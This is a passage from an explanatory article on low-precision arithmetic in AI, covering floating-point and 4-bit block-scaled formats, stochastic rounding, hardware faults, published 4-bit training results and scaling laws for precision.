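# Whether Reduced Numerical Precision or Reliability in Computation Limits AI Capability or Risk

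## Number formats, rounding and hardware faults

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, and training or running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding them. Computer chips do this arithmetic inexactly. A chip stores each number in a fixed count of bits (binary digits), so it has to round most numbers to the nearest value those bits can express. Occasionally, a chip also returns a wrong result. Over the past decade, developers have cut the number of bits from 32 to 16, then to 8 and lately to 4, because shorter numbers take less memory and less time to process. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that 4-bit multiplication runs four to six times as fast as 16-bit multiplication on the company's Blackwell chips. A model with 70 billion parameters fills about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers and just under 40 in 4-bit ones.

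This inexactness raises questions about both capability and risk. The first is how much skill a model loses when its arithmetic gets coarser or its hardware less dependable. The second is whether such a model is safer, because it can do less, or more dangerous, because it no longer behaves as it did when its developers tested it. Answering the first doesn't settle the second, since a model could keep nearly all of its test scores in 4 bits and still lose some of its trained refusals. Someone worried about fast AI progress might also welcome a loss of capability that engineers regret.

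### Range and precision

Most AI arithmetic uses floating-point numbers, which are a binary form of scientific notation. UW PLSE's *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats* (2025), from the programming-languages group at the University of Washington, gives the standard form:

x = (−1)^s × 1.m × 2^e

The sign bit s makes the number positive or negative. The exponent e determines which two neighbouring powers of two the number lies between, and the mantissa m determines its position within that interval. Adding exponent bits extends a format's range to larger and smaller magnitudes, while adding mantissa bits increases its precision by making the steps between numbers finer. Engineers also use "precision" loosely for the total number of bits, as in "4-bit precision". The steps double in size at every power of two, so the rounding error stays roughly proportional to the number.

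Two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, make different tradeoffs between range and precision. FP16, the older format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. BF16, developed at Google, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. FP16 can represent 257 exactly, but not 70,000, because its largest finite value is 65,504. BF16's range extends far beyond 70,000, but its values near 257 are 2 apart, so 257 rounds to 256.

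| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Step between 1 and 2 | 3.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 3.29999995 |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 3.3008 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 3.2969 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 and 3 | 448 | 0.125 | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 and 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 and 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

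Losing range turned out to be a bigger problem for neural networks than losing precision. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) reported that training an object-detection network in FP16 broke down because many of the gradients (the numbers that determine how each weight should change) were too small for the format and became zero. Multiplying all the gradients by 8 before rounding fixed this. BF16 makes this scaling unnecessary. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) attributed the format's appeal to its having the same range as FP32, which let developers switch without retuning anything. BF16 is still the most common format in language-model training, according to *ZipCCL* (2026).

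No single division of 8 bits between exponent and mantissa suited every purpose, so *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) proposed two formats. Their names give the number of bits in each part, so E4M3 has four for the exponent and three for the mantissa. The paper recommended E4M3 for weights and for the values passing through the network, and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. Number formats usually reserve some bit patterns for infinity and for "not a number", which marks a failed calculation. Removing infinity from E4M3 and keeping only one mantissa pattern for "not a number" raised the format's largest value from 240 to 448.

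### Block scaling, worked by hand

FP4 has sixteen bit patterns. One bit is the sign, which leaves eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. No pattern is left to represent infinity or a failed calculation. A model's numbers aren't confined to the range from −6 to 6, so FP4 is of little use without block scaling. In block scaling, software divides a small group of neighbouring numbers by a common factor, rounds the results to FP4, and stores the factor with them so that the chip can multiply it back in.

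The two versions that matter in practice are MXFP4 and NVIDIA's NVFP4. MXFP4, which *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) describes along with related 6-bit and 8-bit formats, uses blocks of 32 numbers that share one 8-bit scale, which must be a power of two. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and an FP8 scale, which can take values between the powers of two, plus one FP32 scale for the whole array. *MXCode* (2026) calculates the storage per number, including the block scale, as the element's bits plus the scale's bits divided by the block size. This gives 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits for MXFP4 and 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits for NVFP4.

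The usual rule sets the scale so that the largest number in the block maps to 6, the largest FP4 value. For a block containing 12, 3.3 and 0.4, the scale is 12/6 = 2. Dividing by 2 gives 6, 1.65 and 0.2. The nearest FP4 values are 6, 1.5 and 0, and multiplying back by 2 gives 12, 3.0 and 0. The largest number is unchanged, 3.3 is off by 9%, and 0.4 is rounded to zero.

Without the 12, the largest number is 3.3 and the scale drops to 0.55. Then 3.3 maps to 6 and comes back as 3.3, while 0.4 divided by 0.55 is about 0.73, which rounds to 0.5 and comes back as about 0.28. That is inaccurate, but it isn't zero. Any number smaller than one twenty-fourth of the largest in its block rounds to zero. This is why outliers, the few unusually large values in a network, cause so much trouble at 4 bits. *M2XFP* (2026) therefore calls the reliance on one shared scale a critical accuracy bottleneck for language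 models.

In the second case, MXFP4 can't store the scale of 0.55, and NVIDIA's practice is to round it up to the next power of two, which is 1. The number 3.3 then becomes 3, and the FP4 values 4 and 6, a quarter of the few magnitudes available, go unused. The number 0.4 becomes 0.5, which is slightly closer than before, but only by chance. With the 12 present, the two formats give the same result because the scale, 2, is already a power of two.

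"FP4" therefore refers to more than one 4-bit format, and a result for one may not carry over to another. A general standard is being developed, but *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* (Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff, 2026) still described it as a draft in June 2026. Until it is finished, the specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry consortium, serves as the standard for formats of 8 bits and below, as UW PLSE notes.

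### Stochastic rounding

Rounding to the nearest value is the best choice for a single number, but it can cause large errors over many small additions. For example, if a weight can only take whole-number values and starts at 5, a training step that should add 0.1 leaves it unchanged, because 5.1 rounds back to 5. After a thousand such steps, the weight is still 5 when it should be 105.

Stochastic rounding chooses between the two neighbouring grid values at random, with odds that depend on how close each one is:

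probability of rounding up = (x − lower neighbour) / (upper neighbour − lower neighbour)

The weight 5.1 rounds up to 6 with probability 0.1 and down to 5 with probability 0.9, so the average is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.1, the unrounded number. After a thousand such updates, a weight that starts at 5 will be at 105 on average, give or take nine or ten. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding*, a survey by El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026), reports that when n numbers are summed, the worst-case error grows in proportion to n under ordinary rounding, but under stochastic rounding the error grows, with high probability, only as the square root of n.

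Stochastic rounding adds more noise to each individual result. When it rounds 5.1 up to 6, the error is 0.9, nine times the error from rounding to the nearest integer. The method therefore helps where small errors would otherwise build up in one direction, and does harm elsewhere. NVIDIA's engineers use it only for gradients. In a test model with 1.2 billion parameters, applying it to the weights or the intermediate values made training diverge, meaning that the prediction error kept growing instead of falling.

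Recent chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Graphcore have built-in stochastic rounding, but they use a limited number of random bits per operation, so the rounding probabilities are very slightly off. The number of bits also differs between chips. El Arar and colleagues point out that AMD and NVIDIA chips may produce different results even when given identical random numbers.

### Which numbers, and when

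Quantization means rounding a model's numbers to a format with fewer bits. It can apply to weights, which the model learns and keeps, to activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input, and to gradients, which exist only during training. It can also apply to a language model's attention cache (or KV cache), which stores intermediate results for the text so far that the model rereads each time it produces another word.

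Which numbers are worth rounding depends on what slows the machine down. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) explains that training is mostly limited by the speed of multiplication. Answering a few users at a time is limited by how fast the chip can fetch weights from memory, and working through a long text by how fast it can fetch the cache. For a cheap chatbot on a small machine, rounding only the weights can be enough. Making training cheaper requires rounding both inputs to each multiplication, because otherwise the chip can't use its faster low-bit circuits.

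When the rounding happens matters as much, and it distinguishes three practices with similar names. Post-training quantization rounds a finished model, usually only its weights, with no further training. It is the easiest to do, so developers tend to try it first. If the model's performance drops too much, they turn to quantization-aware training, in which the model trains with rounded weights and can adjust to the rounding. This doesn't make training cheaper, because the multiplications still run in high precision. Low-precision training does make it cheaper, because the multiplications during training take low-bit inputs. A claim that "4 bits are enough" may refer to any of the three, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

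Low-precision training nearly always keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, called the master weights, a safeguard that Narang and colleagues recommended in 2017. Each training step rounds the master weights to low precision, uses the rounded version for most of the multiplication, and applies the update to the master weights. Thousands of tiny updates can then add up in the master weights until they are large enough to change the rounded version.

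Without the master copy, weight updates can be lost in two ways. An update may be too small for the format to represent. In a Mandarin speech-recognition model, about 5% of gradient values were below the smallest magnitude in FP16 even before the learning rate shrank them further. An update can also be representable but too small relative to the weight to change it. In FP16, this happens once the weight is more than about 2,000 times larger than the update. BF16 has coarser steps, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Updating the speech model's 16-bit weights directly caused an 80% relative loss in accuracy, while training with the master copy matched the FP32 result.

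Stochastic rounding is another way to address the same problem and could in principle replace the high-precision copy of the weights, but developers still keep that copy. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes "4-bit training" of a 12-billion-parameter model, in which most of the multiplications, but not the whole system, used 4 bits. The master weights, accumulated gradients and optimizer records (running statistics that set the size of each update) all stayed in FP32. The attention calculations also stayed in higher precision, as did 16% of the linear layers, the type of layer that does most of the multiplication.

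### Rounding, nondeterminism and faults

Rounding is a design choice. The number format and rounding rule are in the chip's specification, and the same calculation done in the same order gives the same error each time. This is true even of stochastic rounding if the random numbers are the same. Developers can therefore measure how rounding affects a model before they release it, and can even train the model to tolerate it.

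Nondeterminism means that the same model gives different outputs for the same input. This can happen even when every operation is correct, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In BF16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice to 256 gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The same thing happens in FP32 at around 16.8 million. Chips split long sums differently depending on their type and workload, and the resulting small differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the texts diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports such differences across twelve hardware and workload settings, even though the models always picked the most probable next word. Willison (2025), citing Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM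 Inference*, says the main cause in practice is the changing load on the server.

A hardware fault makes a chip return a result that its specification rules out, for example because a defective circuit multiplies wrongly or a stored bit flips. If the error goes undetected, it is called silent data corruption. Unlike rounding error, it does not follow from the chosen number format, may never recur, and can be far larger than the gap between neighboring representable numbers. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of 0.5 in BF16 gives 0.504, which is no worse than ordinary rounding, but flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Block scaling adds a further risk, because one flipped bit in a shared scale corrupts all 16 or 32 numbers that use it.

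Good results with 4-bit models are therefore weak evidence that models can tolerate unreliable chips. A model that tolerates a small, fixed error in every number may not tolerate an enormous error in one number at an unpredictable moment. Conversely, eliminating hardware faults would not eliminate rounding error.

### Four views

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about its consequences, and their views fall into four groups. The first is that good scaling and a few high-precision parts let models use fewer bits with little loss of capability. The second is that precision limits capability, so a model with too few bits performs like a smaller model, even if it costs less to run. The third is that governments or chip makers should deliberately limit hardware, in its precision or in other respects, to restrict what AI systems can do. The fourth is that imprecise or faulty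 hardware adds risk, because errors can damage a model's safety training, or its developers' ability to check it, while leaving the model capable enough to do harm.

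## The view that fewer bits cost little capability

On the first of the four views, precision uses up computing resources, so a developer who can drop some bits without hurting a model should do so, and can use the freed resources for a bigger model or more training. People who hold this view argue that each cut in precision so far has caused problems at first, and that engineers have then found a way around them.

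The history of training mostly supports this view. Training in 16 bits matched training in 32 bits in 2017, and researchers trained networks with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) in 2018. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 to pretrain its V3 model, pretraining being the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, a report from the chip maker AMD, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the DeepSeek run as the demonstration that 8 bits work for frontier-scale models, and the debate is now about whether 4 bits do too.

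### The 12-billion-parameter comparison

The best controlled evidence comes from *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. NVIDIA's engineers trained two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), one with NVFP4 multiplications and the other with FP8. For the first 80% of training, the NVFP4 model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's. The engineers then began lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and the gap widened to slightly above 1.5% as the rate fell.

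The test scores show little sign of that gap.

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| AGIEval (exam questions in English) | 67.01 | 70.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 81.87 | 85.53 |
| Commonsense, average of five tests | 77.29 | 76.75 |
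| Code, average of two tests | 59.52 | 56.67 |

The 4-bit model's main shortfall is in code. NVIDIA's engineers suspect noise, because its score on one of the two coding tests dropped at the last checkpoint. They may be right, but then the model's gains could be noise too. Coarser arithmetic has no obvious way of improving school mathematics by three points, so differences of about that size probably reflect chance in both directions, and a single pair of runs can't reveal a smaller real loss. The comparison also covers only the step from 8 bits to 4, not from 16. And because the engineers scored both models in BF16, the table covers the effect of training in 4 bits, but not how well a model runs in 4 bits.

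A second experiment in the same study supports the view more strongly. When the engineers switched the 4-bit run to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, for the last 18% of training, its loss caught up with that of the matching FP8 run. Switching only the forward pass (the calculation that turns an input into a prediction) cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5% while moving only about 6% of the total computation to higher precision. If trillions of tokens of 4-bit updates had permanently damaged the weights, such a short period of higher precision should not have repaired them. A switch in the last 1% of training recovered less, though, presumably because the updates had by then become too small to change the weights much.

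The study also allows a rough estimate of how much extra training it takes to close a loss gap. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4, and MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. Closing one percentage point of the gap thus took about a third more training. At that rate, NVFP4 would need somewhat over 50% more tokens to match BF16, but its multiplications run four to six times as fast. This is a crude extrapolation from one model size and one training length. Multiplication is also only part of the training time, and NVIDIA's engineers, who were concerned with accuracy, didn't report how much time the whole run saved. The estimate does show how a developer could use a format with a visible loss gap and still reach the same loss in less time.

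### What the four techniques repair

When NVIDIA's engineers put every linear layer into NVFP4 with ordinary rounding and took no precautions, training diverged early. They used four techniques to prevent this.

One technique is to keep the most sensitive layers in BF16. Rounding errors in the weight gradients were largest in the last few layers, and keeping those layers in higher precision improved stability more than any of the other techniques.

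Random Hadamard transforms deal with outliers. The transform replaces a group of numbers with scaled sums and differences of them, which spreads one large value over the whole group. A lone 12 among fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of magnitude 3, so it no longer dictates a large scale for the block. The result of the multiplication survives because the software transforms both inputs. For two pairs of numbers, (a, b) and (c, d), the product is ac + bd, and after the transform it is

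[(a + b)(c + d) + (a − b)(c − d)] / 2 = ac + bd

Random sign flips make it unlikely that a regular pattern of outliers lines up with the transform and passes through it intact. NVIDIA's engineers apply the transform only to the multiplication that computes weight gradients. In a 1.2-billion-parameter test model, applying it to the other two multiplications in a layer worsened the results, possibly because the transform adds rounding error of its own.

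Two-dimensional scaling gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, so that each weight rounds to the same value in the forward and backward passes. Training uses each weight matrix in the forward pass and its transpose in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. With ordinary blocks of 16, a weight shares a scale with its row neighbours in the forward pass and its column neighbours in the backward pass, so it can round to two different values. For example, a weight of 0.4 would round to 0 if the largest value in its row block were 12, but to about 0.28 if the largest value in its column block were 3.3. The backward pass would then compute the gradient of a slightly different function from the one used in the forward pass.

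Stochastic rounding stops errors in the gradients from building up in one direction. In the 12-billion-parameter model, both multiplications that use gradients needed it.

The engineers tested the techniques by removing them one at a time from the 12-billion-parameter run at 3.43 trillion tokens. Each removal raised the loss. Smaller models were less sensitive to these choices. The size of the Hadamard transform made almost no difference at 1.2 billion parameters, but at 12 billion a transform that was too small raised the loss. This makes it harder to predict from small experiments whether an even coarser format will work.

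Wang and colleagues have since tried three of the four techniques, all except the BF16 layers at the ends of the network, on a 20-billion-parameter model in MXFP4. They also encountered oscillation. If a master weight drifts between 2.49 and 2.51, its rounded version keeps jumping between 2 and 3, so a negligible change in the stored weight causes a large change in the weight the model uses. To reduce this, they compared how far the two weights moved over every 200 steps. If the rounded weight moved more than four times as far as the master weight, the software set the master weight to the rounded value. This halved the remaining gap, leaving a final loss of 3.3350, compared with 3.3283 in BF16.

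The 4-bit run also needed only 5% more steps than BF16 to reach a target loss, compared with 20% more without the remedy. The 5% figure is approximate, because the team checked the loss every 768 steps and the two runs were exactly one check apart. The test was also short, at about 2 billion tokens, and the team simulated the 4-bit arithmetic in software on AMD's chips. The result is useful mainly as a sign that NVIDIA's recipe works when a competitor uses it.

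### Production models in 2026

NVIDIA now uses 4-bit pretraining for models that it releases. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many small subnetworks ("experts") for each token, so about 12 billion parameters are active at a time. NVIDIA pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens, using the 4-bit NVFP4 recipe from beginning to end but keeping some sensitive parts in 8 or 16 bits.

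At 19 trillion tokens, the engineers tested whether to stop using 4-bit precision by switching a branch of the run to MXFP8 and training it to 20.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but no test score showed a lasting gain, so they stayed with 4 bits. This suggests that the lost precision affected nothing the tests measure, but the tests may have been too noisy to show a small gain, as in the 12-billion-parameter study.

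One visible side effect of training Super was that the number of weight gradients that were exactly zero kept growing, and by the end it equalled 7% of the model's parameters. In the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after 1 trillion tokens, and switching back to BF16 brought the number down to normal. Many of the corresponding BF16 gradients were below 10⁻¹², so NVFP4 was mostly discarding values that were already tiny. The BF16 version of Nano also reached a similar number of zeros, but much later in training.

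*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the recipe to 550 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's engineers estimated the effect of 4-bit training on the model's loss. They switched a copy of the model to BF16 at three points, trained it for another 74 billion tokens and compared its loss with that of the main run.

| Start of BF16 branch | Loss gap over first 5 billion tokens | Loss gap over last 5 billion tokens |
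|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

The 0.03% gap is not evidence in favor of 4-bit training, because the model began to diverge in both formats at around 16 trillion tokens, and the gap closed while both were getting worse. The other two rows are the informative ones, and their gaps are smaller than those NVIDIA had measured on smaller models. However, these gaps had grown a little by the end of the branches, so a model trained in BF16 from the start might have been further ahead.

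The engineers never found the cause of that divergence. They got past it by going back to the point about 15 trillion tokens into training and lowering the learning rate early, which also ended training sooner than planned. Switching to BF16 didn't help, so the 4-bit arithmetic in use at the time probably didn't cause the divergence. But the switch came too late to rule out damage from earlier 4-bit training on trillions of tokens.

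Running the finished model in few bits is a separate step. NVIDIA describes on its developer site how it shrank Ultra from 1,121 gigabytes to 352.3 by storing most of the experts in NVFP4 and the rest of the model in 8 or 16 bits, an average of 5.03 bits per weight. The usual rule scales each block of numbers so that the largest maps to 6. The FP4 grid has nothing between 4 and 6, so in a block of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the 30 becomes 26. Mapping the largest number to 4 instead stores this block exactly, as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The software picks whichever option gives the smaller error. The compressed model's median test result was 98.5% of the BF16 model's. Using 7.19 bits per weight instead of 5.03 raised the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only from 84.33 to 84.52, but going down to 4.85 bits lowered the score on a test with long documents by 2.4 points.

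DeepSeek was more cautious. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company introduced 4-bit numbers only in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. It used quantization-aware training for the expert weights and for the component that selects which earlier parts of a long text the model attends to. At each step, the software rounds the FP32 master weights to MXFP4, converts them to FP8 and multiplies in FP8. The conversion loses nothing because FP8's extra exponent bits can cover the differences between the blocks' scales. When the model generates practice answers during reinforcement learning, it runs on real FP4 weights, as it does when deployed to users.

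DeepSeek's largest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, and the company estimates that it trails the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months. Storing the experts in 4 bits evidently didn't prevent that performance. But DeepSeek's description of the method includes no scores for a version without it, so we don't know how much the 4-bit weights reduce capability, if at all. For now, the 4-bit weights mainly save memory, since current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8.

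Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the result. NVIDIA sells chips with built-in 4-bit circuits, AMD competes with it, and DeepSeek was describing its own product. NVIDIA has released Nemotron's weights, recipe and training data, so outsiders can check the final scores, but few could afford to repeat the training. The strongest closed models provide little evidence because their developers largely don't publish the number formats they use. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B runs with MXFP4 weights, but outsiders can infer little from it about the company's closed models.

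### Ternary weights

Some researchers have gone far below 4 bits. In a ternary model every weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, and multiplying by a weight means only adding, subtracting or skipping. For *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ternary models and 16-bit counterparts on the same 100 billion tokens. At 700 million parameters the ternary model was worse, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.87 against 12.33. At 3 billion it was slightly better, with 9.91 against 10.04.

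*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a ternary model with 2 billion parameters that the same Microsoft group trained next, on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.2 on a set of standard tests, close to the 55.2 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 16-bit model from Alibaba. Its weights needed 0.4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.6 for Qwen's. The models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the numerical format.

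The ternary results are the most striking support for the view, but they rest on the least evidence. DeepSeek's largest model has 800 times as many parameters as the 2-billion-parameter ternary model, and NVIDIA's experience with Hadamard transforms suggests that small-scale results may not hold at larger scales. The method also does little to reduce the compute needed for training, which still depends on high-precision master weights, and the activations use 8 bits.

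### Why rounding does so little harm

A 4-bit layer is surprisingly inaccurate on its own. In a stress test on artificial data with planted outliers, Wang and colleagues compared the output of an MXFP4 layer with the BF16 result. The signal-to-noise ratio was 13.48 decibels, which means a typical error of about 21% of the signal. The error was about 28% for the gradient that the layer passes backwards. Yet the model they trained with this arithmetic reached a final loss within about 0.2% of the BF16 loss.

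Averaging explains part of this. Suppose a layer adds up n products of similar size a, and rounding gives each an independent error of typical relative size δ. The errors partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of n:

relative error of the sum ≈ (√n × δ × a) / (n × a) = δ / √n

Many layers in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model add 5,120 products at a time. If the products all have the same sign and their errors are independent, errors of 10% in the products would become an error of 0.14% in the sum. If the products have mixed signs and largely cancel, the true sum grows only as the square root of the number of products, as the error does, so the relative error stays near 10%. Averaging therefore preserves a signal that many inputs share, but not a faint one. It also fails when the errors aren't independent, for instance when one outlier causes all its neighbours to be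 rounded to zero.

Training can tolerate a lot of error in the gradients as long as the error has no consistent direction. Each step estimates the gradient from a random sample of text, so the estimate is noisy even in FP32, and unbiased rounding only adds to that noise. Biased rounding is more damaging. Ordinary rounding turns many small gradients into zeros, which weakens the updates step after step. Wang and colleagues therefore kept stochastic rounding, which is unbiased, even though it made the backward gradient less accurate in their stress test.

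More generally, the size of the rounding error did not reliably predict the harm it did. NVIDIA tried a way of choosing scales for Ultra that cut the error in the weights by a further 27%, but saw no consistent improvement in test scores. Wang and colleagues tried two refinements that barely changed the accuracy of a single layer, but each raised the validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) by about 0.2, many times the gap they were trying to close.

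Sums need high precision. NVIDIA's chips multiply FP4 numbers but add up the products in FP32. Ultra's training first diverged at about 8 trillion tokens, well before the unexplained divergence, and the engineers traced the problem to a change they had made to speed up communication between chips. They had begun to accumulate the gradients of the output layer in BF16 instead of FP32. Two auxiliary parts of the model, which predict tokens further ahead, contributed to those sums with a weight of only 0.05 each, and with BF16's 7 mantissa bits their contributions almost disappeared. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32 sums restored stability. Training had been stable with 4-bit multiplication for trillions of tokens but failed with 16-bit addition, so the claim that using fewer bits barely reduces capability holds for the inputs to multiplication but not for every number in the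 system.

### The argument from the brain

Some supporters of this view also argue from biology. Synapses, the connections between nerve cells, are noisy and often fail to pass on a signal, yet human intelligence depends on them. These supporters conclude that high capability doesn't require high precision.

The usual figure for a synapse's precision comes from *Nanoconnectomic Upper Bound on the Variability of Synaptic Plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). The team reconstructed a small piece of hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, from electron-microscope images and looked for pairs of synapses that one nerve fibre had formed on the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in a pair have received the same history of signals, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. The paired synapses were nearly identical in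 size, and from the small differences the team calculated that synapses have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

That estimate is close to NVFP4's 4.5 bits per number, but the match means little. The estimate is a minimum, so synapses may store more. It also measures only the information in a synapse's size. A synapse could hold slower internal chemical states that accumulate small changes before its size shifts, much as master weights do.

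The main reply is that the brain may make up for imprecise parts by other means. Bartol and colleagues themselves calculated that synapses respond so erratically that they must average activity over several minutes to reach the precision observed. The brain can also spread one piece of information over many cells, and it keeps learning, so it can correct an error that a model with fixed weights would repeat. Each of these methods takes more time or more parts. The brain is therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't need precise components, but it doesn't show how many more imprecise ones are needed to do the same work.

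## The view that precision limits capability

The brain may get by with imprecise synapses because it has so many of them. People who hold the second view think AI models face the same trade-off. In their view, bits are a resource like parameters and training data, and a developer who removes some must add more of the others to keep the same performance. They accept that models can work in 8 or even 4 bits, but they argue that each bit removed takes more parameters or data to offset than the one before, until offsetting it takes more resources than removing it saves.

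The case rests on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources that went into it. Researchers fit them to many small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. In November 2024, Kumar and colleagues extended the usual law to include precision.

### Bits as parameters

The usual law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as it trains on more text, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their own runs.

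Kumar and colleagues trained models with weights of 3 to 12 bits. A smaller model with finer weights could reach the same loss as a larger model with coarser ones, so they treated lost precision as lost parameters. The effective parameter count is the number of full-precision parameters that would give the same loss, and the formula that fitted best was

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/g))

P is the number of bits, and g measures how sensitive the weights are to losing them. With the fitted g of 2.67, each added bit removes about 31% of the remaining shortfall, so the first few bits matter far more than the last few.

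Activations and the attention cache followed the same pattern with their own constants, and the three effects multiplied. If all three use the same number of bits, and g is the average of the three constants, then

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/g))³

The next step is the cost. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, and Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its number of bits:

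C = (6/16) × N × D × P

Let f(P) be the share of the parameters that remains effective at P bits, so that N = N_eff / f(P). Putting this into the cost formula gives

N_eff × D = (16/6) × C × f(P)/P

The loss depends only on N_eff and D, so the best precision is the one that maximizes f(P)/P, the effective parameters per bit, and it is the same for every budget. Under this law, a developer with ten times the computing power should train a larger model on more data at the same precision.

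The paper's appendix lists the fitted constants, including an offset n for each part of the model. The printed formula omits this offset for readability, so the actual factors have the form 1 − e^(n − P/g). The table applies the constants to a model with 1 billion parameters. The last column shows the effective size of a model that takes as much compute to train as the 16-bit one. Such a model has 2 billion actual parameters at 8 bits and 4 billion at 4 bits.

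| Bits | Weights factor | Activations factor | Cache factor | Effective size | Effective size at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 994 million | 0.99 billion |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 828 million | 1.66 billion |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 740 million | 1.69 billion |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 191 million | 0.76 billion |
| 3 | 0.56 | below zero | 0.51 | none | none |

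Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the compute and removes a sixth of the effective parameters. Going from 8 to 4 halves the compute again but removes more than three quarters of the remainder. The best tradeoff is near 7 bits, in line with the 7 to 8 that Kumar and colleagues report. A 4-bit model would need about 5.2 billion parameters to match the 16-bit one, and Kumar and colleagues warn that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger. The formula fails at 3 bits because the activations factor becomes slightly negative. Training runs with 3-bit activations or a 3-bit cache often diverged, and the team left them out of the fit.

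The best precision is sensitive to details of the fit. Without the offsets, the simplified formula gives effective sizes of 999 million at 16 bits, 951 million at 8, 663 million at 4 and 485 million at 3, and the best precision drops to about 3.7 bits. Kumar and colleagues say that the trends matter more than the constants, which change with the architecture and the data.

The team fitted the law to 465 training runs, with models of 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens, and tested it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. In one test, they trained models with equal compute in formats from FP4 to FP32. Loss was lowest near the predicted 7 to 8 bits, although the law, which they had fitted to integer formats, predicted too high a loss for floating-point formats at 4 bits.

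If the developer has already fixed the size of the model, however, for example because it has to fit on a phone, extra computing power can go only into more data or higher precision. The best precision then rises with the logarithm of the computing budget.

### Why longer training makes rounding worse

Kumar and colleagues' other main finding concerns post-training quantization. The increase in loss from rounding a finished model followed

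δ = c × (D^0.51 / N^0.34) × e^(−P/0.59)

where P is now the number of bits in the rounded weights. Doubling the training data makes the damage about 42% worse, doubling the parameters reduces it by about 21%, and each bit removed multiplies it by more than five.

More training data therefore improves the model before rounding but also increases the damage from rounding. Past some amount of data, the damage grows faster than the improvement, and further training makes the rounded model worse. In the experiments, this happened to a 30-million-parameter model rounded to 3 bits. Each additional bit raises this threshold about fivefold, so at 8 bits it is far beyond any realistic training run. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to become noticeable at around 5 bits and to dominate below that.

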